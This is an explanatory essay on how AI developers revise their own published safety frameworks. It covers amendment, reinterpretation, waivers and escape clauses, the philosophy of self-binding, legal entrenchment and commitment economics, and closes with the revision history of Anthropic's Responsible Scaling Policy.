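# When a party may change the safety rules it wrote for itself, and how to tell revision from evasion

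## What company safety frameworks promise and how a rule can stop binding

Developers of advanced AI models publish safety rules for themselves. Under a typical rule, a developer will not release a model with a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, until certain protections are in place. The developer usually runs the tests and interprets the results, and it can change the rule. This control matters little while the developer's models are far from having the dangerous ability. Once a model comes close, the rule is about to block a release, and the developer can still rewrite the rule to allow it.

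OpenAI reached roughly this point in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattack capabilities, the higher of the two danger levels in its published rules, and it was now rewriting those rules. OpenAI also paused some training and said its new measures tightened its standards. That may be accurate, but outsiders who knew only that the rules were being rewritten could not tell whether the new text would demand more of the company or less.

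### What a framework contains

An AI developer sets out rules of this kind in a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six other signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Williams and Freund still counted twelve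 in March 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI.

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two. A model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented ones, also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR divides the frameworks into nine parts and counts how many of the twelve developers include each.

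| Part of the framework | What the developer sets down | Developers, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Full elicitation | An intention to test in ways that do not understate a model's abilities | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the files that make up a model | 11 |
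| Deployment safeguards | Limits on who can use a model and on what it will do for them | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | When the developer will hold a model back | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the developer will stop building | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Updating the policy | An intention to revise the text, sometimes with a procedure | 12 |

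Every developer on the list provides for changing its framework, and three of them, on METR's reading, state no condition under which they would hold back a release. Others do state such a condition, sometimes in very firm terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic gave up that promise in its February 2026 revision. METR notes that nobody has settled what level of risk is acceptable.

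The people who apply these rules work for the companies the rules restrain. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for approving development and release decisions and for making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

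Companies also control changes to the text. None of the amendment clauses that METR quotes requires the consent of anyone outside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and that same officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to help oversee it. Magic, a smaller developer, says it may raise its thresholds with its board's approval and advice from outside experts. Microsoft expects that better science may add requirements or "remove the need for existing requirements", and promises to publish updates "where appropriate".

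California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, including that companies record and explain changes. In response, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), in May alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Companies still choose most of what their frameworks contain.

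### Five ways to launch on time

Suppose a developer has published the rule "no release above threshold T without safeguard S". A model is above T if it can help someone with an ordinary science degree make a known biological weapon. S requires a filter that blocks such help and that outside experts have tried and failed to bypass. One week before a planned launch, testers report that the new model is above T. The outside experts have also found a way to bypass the filter, and engineers need two months to repair it. The developer still has five ways to launch on the announced date.

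The developer can amend the rule, which means changing the text openly by a recognised procedure. The board meets, votes and publishes a version with a higher T. The change may be sound. The testers may have discovered that any university library has the answers to their questions for T, so a model can cross T and still give an attacker nothing new. A developer that learned this a year before a launch would make the same correction. Or the directors may have looked for a reason after they heard the result, and the new wording could be identical in either case.

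A company can leave the text of its rule alone and read it differently, which is reinterpretation. Suppose it decides that "release" means opening the model to the general public, and that next week's event is only a "preview". If the preview goes to twenty vetted hospital laboratories, the reading is fair, because the company wrote the rule out of concern about anonymous amateurs. If anyone with a credit card can join, the word "release" has lost its meaning.

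A developer can also change how much evidence its rule requires without amending the text. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. A developer that had followed that practice and then began to require positive proof would be making such a change. A finding of "not yet above T" can therefore reflect a test result or a new reading of the rule, and outsiders will struggle to know which. Vague wording makes this easier, and may mean that a developer never needs to amend its rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that readers could hardly predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice found among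 its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

A rule can also stop binding through a waiver, which is a decision not to apply the rule in one instance while leaving it in force. Suppose the experts' way round the filter works only through uploaded images, and the developer launches with image uploads switched off. S has still failed its test, so the rule still forbids the launch, but the people it protects are about as safe as the rule would have made them. A waiver is defensible in that case, but not when the reason given is that the launch invitations have already been sent. If the company grants that kind of waiver again for the next two models, it has in effect repealed the rule without a vote.

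An escape clause is an exception written into a rule in advance, with the conditions for using it. For example, the rule might end with "unless another developer has already released a model above T without S". OpenAI has a similar clause, which lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. In the invented example, a developer that invokes the clause is doing what it warned it might do if the rival's model has been on sale for a month and independent testers have placed it above T. If the evidence is a rumour and a marketing chart, the developer is using the clause as a pretext. Williams and Freund point out that when an exception depends on marginal risk, meaning the risk one developer adds to what others already create, a company relying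 on it has an incentive to argue that its own addition is small even when it is not.

Finally, the developer can launch anyway, which is a breach. It may hide the test result, or admit it and apologise. A breach may be excusable, for instance if a team misfiled the report, but it is still not compliance, and the unchanged text remains a standard for judging the company. In that narrow respect, an open breach damages the rule less than a clever reinterpretation does.

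A company can thus amend, reinterpret or waive a rule, or invoke an escape clause, either honestly or evasively. In this example it follows the same formal steps in both cases, so the method it chose does not settle whether it was entitled to use it. The honest and evasive versions differ in whether the reason would have persuaded anyone who was not considering a launch, and in whether the people the rule protects end up less safe.

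Amendment and interpretation can also be hard to tell apart in practice. In July 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI systems that dramatically speed up AI progress. The company made clear that a constant or slowing overall pace would not count, even if it estimated that progress would have been far slower without AI tools. This could be called an amendment or a written interpretation. Because it narrowed the threshold, a suspicious reader might have thought the company was preparing a way to avoid it. But whatever its purpose, the change did not prevent Anthropic from finding the threshold met for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company told the US securities regulator it had made that determination, based on what it expected from future models.

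### Reasons to keep the rules changeable

A main argument for letting companies revise their safety rules easily is that the first drafts were guesses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, which weakens the case for keeping those thresholds fixed. Anthropic's changelog records two corrections based on later experience. The company's 2023 policy automatically required stronger protections once a model reached a certain level of autonomous replication, roughly the ability to copy itself and keep itself running. By October 2024 the company had concluded that this level did not call for those protections, and it made reaching the level a reason for further testing instead. In the same revision it moved its full round of tests from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had pushed staff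 to test often at the expense of testing well.

These are the company's own explanations, and both changes relaxed a requirement. Other revisions tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to call for outside review of its risk reports. METR's *Published company policies*, another index, lists nine versions of this policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

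Circumstances also change. A developer may write a rule expecting rivals to adopt similar ones, then find that they have not. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many of these measures are voluntary, which may make them more adaptable but may also be a limitation.

A rule that nobody can change may also bias the testing it depends on. If crossing T means an indefinite halt, everyone in the company has a reason not to find that the model has crossed T. Anthropic gave this as one reason for its 2026 revision. Williams and Freund's first reaction to that revision was "rather negative", but they came to think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow.

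### Reasons to make change hard

Other people act on these promises. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and that such documents served as a foundation for legislation. They worry that other developers will treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that people relied on the company's earlier promises, and that withdrawing a promise does harm even when the reason is strong and the promise was never a hard commitment. He also thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. Both points seem right. An advance announcement lets people adjust their plans, but it does not undo decisions they have already made in reliance on the old text. Philosophers have long asked whether a promise ever binds anyone if its maker can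 cancel it.

Commercial pressure is the other reason, and it is worse in the week before the launch. By then the developer knows fairly exactly what two months of delay will cost, and it will bear that cost itself. The harm that S would prevent is uncertain and would fall mostly on strangers. The people who wrote the rule two years earlier weighed the same things without a launch approaching. That is a large part of the point of self-binding, which means adopting a rule now to limit one's own later choices.

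Anthropic reported on 10 November 2026 that it had met its research threshold. Nine days later it sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks's organisation had led a public statement against the company the day before the sale. Anthropic did make the unwelcome finding, and investors could read it. But under the current policy the finding alone does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, because any duty to delay depends on what its competitors are doing. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a company would behave if the same finding meant giving up the sale.

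The two sets of reasons are hard to trade off because both apply most strongly at the same time. A developer learns most about whether T is in the right place when it tests a model near T, which is also when it has the most to gain from moving T. A ban on late changes would stop the developer from using its best evidence. But if the developer may change the text whenever it likes, outsiders can rely only on trust, which Mowshowitz, in his companion post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identifies as the central principle of the new policy.

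## Whether anyone can be bound by a rule they are free to change

The best-known argument that nobody can be bound by a rule they are free to change comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. He held in "Of Civill Lawes", chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), that a sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the laws of the state. He reasoned that a sovereign can repeal any troublesome law, and that anyone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. He concluded more generally that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound".

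In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer applied this point about law to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out his three premises. If Ann owes Ben a duty, Ben has a right against her. Ben can give up that right and so release her from the duty. Nobody can release himself from an obligation. These premises conflict if someone owes a duty to himself, because he would hold the right and could release himself. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself, and that a man who "promises himself" to exercise has only made a firm decision.

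To apply the argument to a developer's safety rule, we need an extra step, because it is not obvious that the developer owes the rule to itself. In full the argument runs:

1. The person to whom someone owes a duty can waive it.
2. A party that imposes a rule on itself owes that rule to itself.
3. So the party can waive the rule whenever it likes.
4. Anyone who can waive a duty whenever they like is not bound by it.
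5. So no party is bound by a rule that it imposed on itself.

The conclusion does not follow if step 1, step 2 or step 4 is false, and philosophers have found something wrong with each.

### Bound until released

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that being able to free yourself from a rule does not mean you are already free of it. A king who bans littering and then drops his rubbish in the street has broken the law, even if he could have repealed it that morning. Muñoz applies Cohen's reply to morality in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*. A student who may drop a class still has to attend until she signs the form to drop it.

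Muñoz also tests Hobbes's slogan in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊p stands for "p is permissible", the slogan becomes ◊◊p → ◊p, meaning that if it is permissible to make p permissible, p is already permissible. Muñoz's counterexample is a state that bans birthday cakes but grants exceptions to people who petition for one. Petitioning is allowed, and baking is allowed after a successful petition, but baking without a petition is still illegal. Similarly, a developer's board may be entitled to raise a capability threshold on Tuesday so that the company can release its model on Wednesday, but releasing the model on Monday would still be a breach.

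This defends the idea of a self-imposed duty, but Muñoz admits that the duty is weak. The king's law gives him a reason not to litter without first changing the law, but it gives him no reason to refrain from littering. Muñoz compares this to promising a lift from the airport to a friend who would happily let you off. You owe her the lift, but since you could phone and be excused, the promise alone gives you no reason to drive there. On this view, a safety rule that the directors can amend in five minutes gives them a reason to amend it before a launch it forbids, but no reason to delay the launch.

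Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, thinks Muñoz concedes too much. If a duty gave no reason to comply, it would make no sense to blame anyone for breaking it. And the promise to the accommodating friend lapses only if the driver phones first. If he simply fails to turn up, he has broken his word, however easy-going she is. Schaab is answering Paul Schofield, who said that a person who can waive her duties to herself is like a detainee holding the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab replies that the keys are hard to use. He draws on Yuliya Kanygina's contrast between a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado and a leading scientist who does the same after concluding that the possible breakthrough justifies the risk. The scientist has released herself from a duty not to harm herself, whereas the student has only ignored his.

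Schaab's account fits organisations better than people because an organisation, unlike a person on a diet, can decide in advance that a considered release from a rule requires notice, written reasons and a second vote a month later. Organisations also need such requirements more than people do. Directors who want to launch next week will sincerely believe they have thought the matter through, and outsiders cannot inspect their state of mind but can check whether a month has passed.

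Step 1, that the person who is owed a duty can always waive it, has exceptions too. Muñoz reports several from the philosopher Daniel Kading. Someone who has died cannot release you from a promise you made to her. Someone may also have promised that she would never release you, or may have given the power of release to a third party. Muñoz thinks these cases help little with ordinary duties to oneself, since nobody makes deathbed promises to himself. The third-party exception matters a good deal for institutions, because a company can give the power of release to somebody else.

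Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman binds himself by giving someone else the power to release him. He is a young socialist who expects to inherit land and to grow conservative with age. He signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and asks her to refuse even if he later begs her. The arrangement may well hold, because he cannot revoke it without her, but it is less clear that he was entitled to make it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schofield treats the nobleman as wronging his older self by restricting what he can do. The young man may also have been mistaken about land reform. A party that wrote an early safety framework is in a similar position, because it had to guess at its thresholds.

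### Owing the rule to other people

Step 2 looks like the weakest part of the argument. A company that publishes a safety framework has made a statement to other people, often to win their trust. If the statement is a promise to the public, Singer's premises count against the company, because the public then holds the power to release the company from it.

Not every obligation to another person works like that, however. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, distinguishes two kinds. When you make a promise, only the person you made it to can release you. When you make what Molina calls a commitment, you can also release yourself. His example is sexual fidelity. Paula agrees with John that she will not sleep with other people. While the agreement stands, John can demand that she keep to it and blame her if she does not. But she has not given him permanent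 authority over her sex life, and she can end the obligation by telling him that she is ending it.

Most safety frameworks resemble Paula's agreement more than a promise. All twelve developers in METR's survey said they might revise their texts, so readers had warning that the rules could change. But on Molina's account, a company still owes others compliance until it communicates its decision to stop. An open amendment meets that condition, even if it is unwelcome, but an undisclosed reinterpretation or waiver does not. Paula likewise cannot excuse an affair by pointing out that she could have ended the agreement beforehand.

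Giving notice of a change may not be enough for people who relied on the old text. Molina allows that a person can acquire an obligation without agreeing to one, by leading someone to form strong expectations and rely on them. A developer that told recruits its framework was a reason to join has arguably done this.

Molina holds that promises and commitments both need the other party's acceptance, so neither category fits the people with the most at stake well. The strangers whom an engineered disease might kill have accepted nothing, and most have never heard of the framework. They also cannot release the company, because nobody can ask them all. If only they could release it, a badly placed threshold could never be changed, so someone has to act for them. If no legislature, regulator or trustee does, the company will end up deciding on their behalf whether to release itself.

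### Officers and the organisation

A company also differs from one person giving himself orders because it is made up of many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* trace a version of this reply to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. He accepted that the sovereign people as a whole cannot owe duties to itself, but held that a single citizen can owe duties to the sovereign because he is only a part of it.

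Like the citizen, an engineer who dislikes the safety framework or a product manager with a launch date cannot repeal the rule, and the company can dismiss them for breaking it. Even a chief executive is bound in this sense if changes need a board vote. The rule therefore binds nearly everyone in the company as any workplace rule does. Hobbes's problem remains for the people who can change the rule, and how well this reply answers it depends on whether they are independent of the people who want to launch.

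A rule's interpreter can undo that separation. Hobbes warned that a crafty interpreter could give a law a meaning contrary to the sovereign's, and so become the legislator himself. His remedy was to let the sovereign choose the interpreters. The same danger arises in a company when an executive who is subject to the rule also has the last word on its meaning, because that executive doesn't need to ask the board for an amendment.

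Organisations also outlast the people who make their promises. Canetg (2021), writing on central banks, points out that committee members serve limited terms and that their successors can overturn their commitments. A company is still the party that made a promise, even if a new director can truthfully say that she made none, and it keeps the customers, staff and goodwill that the promise brought in. It would be odd if replacing the board let the company keep those benefits but escape the obligation.

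### Using a rule to change itself

A party that cannot make its rules permanent may still be able to bind itself to a procedure for changing them. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than it was to adopt, for instance because changing it requires a supermajority or someone else's consent. Whether a parliament can entrench its own laws is an old puzzle.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two ideas of an all-powerful parliament. Under *continuing* sovereignty, parliament can always make or repeal any law, so no parliament can bind the next. Under *self-embracing* sovereignty, parliament can also limit its own power permanently. In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the philosopher Peter Suber applies the same distinction to powers of amendment and finds it in John Stuart Mill's view of slavery. Mill held that freedom does not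 include the freedom to give one's freedom away, which makes freedom a continuing power. Hart thought logic could not settle which kind of sovereignty a given parliament has. That depends on what its courts and officials accept, and in Britain they accepted continuing sovereignty.

Courts have had to decide such questions. In 1929 the government of New South Wales, an Australian state, protected the upper house of its parliament by having a law passed that required a referendum to abolish the house or to remove this requirement. The government's opponents won the next election, and in 1930 both houses passed bills to remove the requirement and abolish the upper house, without a referendum on either bill. Members of the upper house sued, and in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932) the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal, ruled for them. The state parliament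 could still abolish its upper house, but it had to hold a referendum first.

The protection held for two reasons. It covered itself, so the new majority could not begin by repealing it. The state parliament was also subject to an imperial statute of 1865, which required colonial legislatures to follow whatever procedure the law in force laid down for changes of this sort. *Trethowan* is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that a body can bind itself with nobody above it.

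*R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005) concerned whether a body given a power on certain conditions can use that power to relax the conditions. An Act of 1911 allowed the British House of Commons to pass most laws without the consent of the House of Lords after a delay of about two years. In 1949 the Commons used this procedure to cut the delay to one year, and in 2004 it used the shortened version to ban hunting with dogs. Supporters of hunting argued that the 1949 change was not a valid use of the procedure, but the judges unanimously disagreed. The 1911 Act does not let the Commons extend the life of a parliament on its own, however, and several of the judges said the Commons could not get round this by using the procedure first to delete that exception and then to postpone the election.

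Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, doubted that it made sense to use an amending clause to change itself. Suber restates the puzzle in *Self-Application*, a chapter of his book. Suppose a constitution says that an amendment is valid if and only if it meets condition K1, say a simple majority. The legislature votes by simple majority to replace this clause with one that says an amendment is valid if and only if it meets K2, a two-thirds majority. The second clause gets its authority only from the first, yet it contradicts the first, and in a valid argument a consistent premise cannot support a conclusion that contradicts it.

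If the two clauses are never in force at the same moment, they do not conflict as laws in force. Ross replied that a problem remains, because the argument that justifies the change still runs from one clause to its opposite. His solution was to assume an unwritten higher rule that requires everyone to obey the existing authority until that authority names a successor. The contents list of *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* describes this rule as an "invisible, immutable amendment clause". Hart answered that some laws can refer to themselves without harm, and Joseph Raz argued that self-amendment does not require self-reference.

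Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, agrees with Ross that self-amendment is contradictory but denies that this matters. Forty-seven of the fifty American states have used an amending clause to change that same clause, and lawyers do not find this controversial. A change becomes law when the relevant people accept it as law, even if it involves a logical contradiction. Suber thinks law can tolerate this paradox but could not tolerate the alternative, in which a rule of change with no higher rule above it could never be changed. When a legislature writes "this rule may not be changed" into a rule, later lawmakers usually change it anyway and the courts usually let them. In practice, entrenchment makes change slower and more public. With Germany's constitutional debt brake, for example, judges struck down an evasion but let an open amendment stand.

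Suppose a company's safety framework says that five of seven directors must approve any higher threshold. If an ordinary majority of four can delete that rule, it protects very little, so the rule has to apply to its own deletion, as the New South Wales law did. Even a well-drafted rule also needs someone outside the board who can refuse to recognise an improper change, which is harder to arrange. Judges could stop the New South Wales bills, but no judge oversees a safety framework on a company's website. If the board ignores its own voting rule and publishes a new text, employees will follow the new text.

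### Why a party would want to be bound

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a sensible government might give up the freedom to do what looks best at the time. In their example, a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. People build anyway, because they can see that once families live there, protecting them will be the best choice left. The government then pays for dams to protect houses it did not want built.

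Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan that is best when the government makes it stops being best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nobody has learned anything new or changed their values, because other people have already acted on their guess about what the government will do. If everyone had known that the government could not build the dams, there would have been no houses to protect. Central banks face the same difficulty. Canetg explains that a bank that cannot credibly commit to its future policy has to react more forcefully when a shock pushes up costs.

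When people doubt that a developer will keep its safety rule, their doubt can make the rule harder to keep. Suppose a developer says it will hold back any model that lacks a certain safeguard. Its sales team doubts this and signs contracts for a spring release, and investors base their expectations on those contracts. By spring, a delay would break the contracts and hurt the share price, so releasing the model without the safeguard may look responsible. If everyone had believed the rule, the contracts would have allowed for a delay.

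In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster used an older story, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, stop their own ears with wax and pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. He expects his desires to change briefly and wants his present judgement to prevail. The ropes work only because other men control them and cannot hear the song or his orders. People have long used the image, including in the dispute over Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause.

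Elster later changed his mind about how far the story applies to politics, conceding in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that constitutions often bind other people rather than those who write them. The New South Wales law is a fair example, since a government facing an election constrained its likely successors. Safety frameworks can work the same way. Founders who distrust future managers may write rules for them, and a company with strong safeguards may hope that its rules become the standard for its rivals. This doesn't make the rules bad, but the people bound by them may have some reason to ask why the judgement of those who wrote them should prevail.

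Both stories also assume that the later wish to change course comes from temptation. A rule that nobody can leave protects against bad reasons for leaving, but it also blocks good ones. Suppose Ulysses, tied high on the mast, sees a rock that the crew have missed. He shouts and struggles just as he would if he were listening to the Sirens, so the crew pull the ropes tighter, as instructed.

### What it costs to leave

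Economists' usual answer is to let the party abandon the rule but penalize it for doing so. Lohmann, a political economist, starts from the idea that a well-designed institution combines credibility with flexibility. She complains that some writers treat the political penalty for overriding a monetary institution as infinite and others treat it as zero. In her 1992 model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can dismiss the banker, but it incurs a penalty if it does. In normal times the penalty outweighs the gain from dismissal, so the government leaves the banker alone. In a severe crisis the government would accept the penalty, and the banker, knowing this, gives way.

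Suppose, using invented numbers, that a party would gain 4 by breaking its rule in an ordinary year, and 12 in the one year out of ten when the rule is plainly mistaken. Each break carries an exit cost, so the party breaks the rule only when the gain is larger than that cost. If the exit cost is zero, it breaks the rule every year. If the cost is above 12, it never breaks the rule, even when the rule is plainly mistaken. If the cost is between 4 and 12, it keeps the rule in ordinary years and breaks it when the rule is plainly mistaken.

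To see which arrangement the party should prefer, suppose also that other people's trust is worth 6 a year to it. They trust the party only while they expect it to keep the rule in ordinary years. Over ten years, nine ordinary and one rare, the party fares as follows.

| Exit cost | Years in which it breaks the rule | Gain from breaking, less exit costs | Trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All ten | 48 | 0 | 48 |
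| 8 | The rare one | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| 20 | None | 0 | 60 | 60 |

With these figures, the party is better off with an exit cost of 8 than with complete freedom or with an exit cost too high ever to be worth paying. The exit cost also means that nobody has to prove the year is a rare one, because a party that pays 8 to leave has shown that leaving is worth more than 8 to it. With a written escape clause, someone has to decide whether its conditions hold.

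The exit cost has to be set carefully even when outsiders control it, because people who begin to expect an exit may act in ways that make one more attractive. Speculators who expect a government to abandon a fixed exchange rate will sell the currency, which makes the rate more expensive to defend. The gain from leaving may then rise from 4 to 9, so an exit cost of 8 no longer deters the party.

A more serious difficulty for companies is that, in these numbers, breaking the rule brings a large gain only when the rule is mistaken. A government that cares about its citizens might gain most from breaking a rule when the rule is doing harm, but a developer may gain most when the launch is most profitable. Suppose a launch would be worth 15 to the developer's shareholders in a year when the safety rule is entirely correct. The developer will pay the exit cost of 8 and launch, and its willingness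 to pay shows only that the launch is valuable. An exit cost high enough to deter this launch would also keep the developer inside the rule in the rare years when the rule is wrong, if leaving would then gain it only 12.

The arrangement fails completely if the party controls the penalty. In an ordinary year, breaking the rule gains it 4 and brings a penalty of 8. If it first lowers the penalty to 3, it can break the rule and come out 1 ahead. If it can cancel the whole penalty, the result is the same as in the first row of the table, because people who foresee this will not trust it. This is Hobbes's argument applied to a penalty instead of a duty.

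Few companies would openly forgive themselves a fine, but they can reduce the penalty for leaving a rule in less conspicuous ways, because most of it depends on how other people react. Lohmann uses the term "audience costs" for the punishment that observers impose on a party that leaves a rule. She notes that some defections damage an institution's credibility, while others go unnoticed or matter too little for anyone to object. A developer that publicly rewrites a threshold may face angry staff and hostile newspapers, but it may face no backlash if it gets the same result by redefining "release" in an internal memo. It can also limit the backlash from the start by promising little. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, find that abandoning a stronger commitment does policymakers more harm, and that this is largely why they hesitate to make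 strong commitments.

A developer that wanted its rule to hold would therefore have to put the cost of abandoning it outside its own control. It could sign contracts that let customers leave without penalty if it launches in breach of the rule, or pay a large deposit to a trustee who has no shares in the company. It would also have to tell the customers or trustee promptly when it changed the rule or began to interpret it differently, since they cannot impose that cost if they do not know about the change.

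## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the end of its pause commitment

Anthropic publishes a changelog and every version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can follow how the company has changed it. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. The most disputed revision took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

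| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets safety levels and implies a duty to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Ties safeguards to capability thresholds; replaces fixed tests with a reasoned case; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; splits the research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next safety level in advance |
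| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from a security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewords the research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel weapons |
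| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewords the research threshold again; guarantees fewer employees the full Risk Reports |

### The original rule and its exception

The first version of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own requirements for security and release. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. The requirement was implicit because Anthropic had promised not to pass certain levels without certain protections, so if the protections were late, it could keep its promise only by waiting.

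The 2023 text also had an escape clause. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. The second version replaced this with a condition that was much easier to meet. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

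The new condition made the pause much less certain, because competitors with weaker safeguards are normal in a market, while a rogue state on the brink of catastrophe may never appear. Anthropic's changelog for that revision lists eleven notable changes but not the wider exception.

The company also stopped naming its tests in advance, and instead had to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The change probably improved testing, but it made the result harder for outsiders to check, because they had to assess a judgement about the evidence as a whole instead of seeing whether a model had failed a named test.

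Anthropic admitted on its policy page to four lapses during the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others it thought better, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. Some evaluations did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Others could not establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required between a tested model and a dangerous one.

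In three of the four cases Anthropic then changed the requirement it had missed. It doubled the three-month interval between evaluations, cleared up the ambiguity about replacing tests, and accepted informal estimates in place of the sixfold margin. It concluded, among other lessons, that it needed more flexibility. The reason for each change is sensible, and few outsiders would have noticed a three-day delay if the company had not reported it. Still, the company found its own breaches, judged them harmless and relaxed the rules concerned, all without needing anyone outside to agree.

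### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The company had changed two of the relevant rules that spring.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Keeping such a promise means writing each set of rules before having a model that they would restrict. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1 of the policy, explaining in the changelog that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. When Obsolete asked about the change for *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, at the launch of Opus 4, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its policy did contain thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the company had originally also promised detailed "warning sign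 evaluations", and that these were missing.

Anthropic had disclosed the change, but not prominently. Its policy page describes version 2.1 as a set of "minor updates" and mentions only the promise that replaced the old one, to reconsider the thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards. Readers had to open the policy document or its marked-up copy to learn that Anthropic had dropped the earlier promise.

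The second change, to the ASL-3 Security Standard, took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before the launch. The standard defines which thieves Anthropic must protect its model weights from. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees working for a capable foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all sophisticated insiders whether or not a state was involved. On its policy page, Anthropic calls this "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

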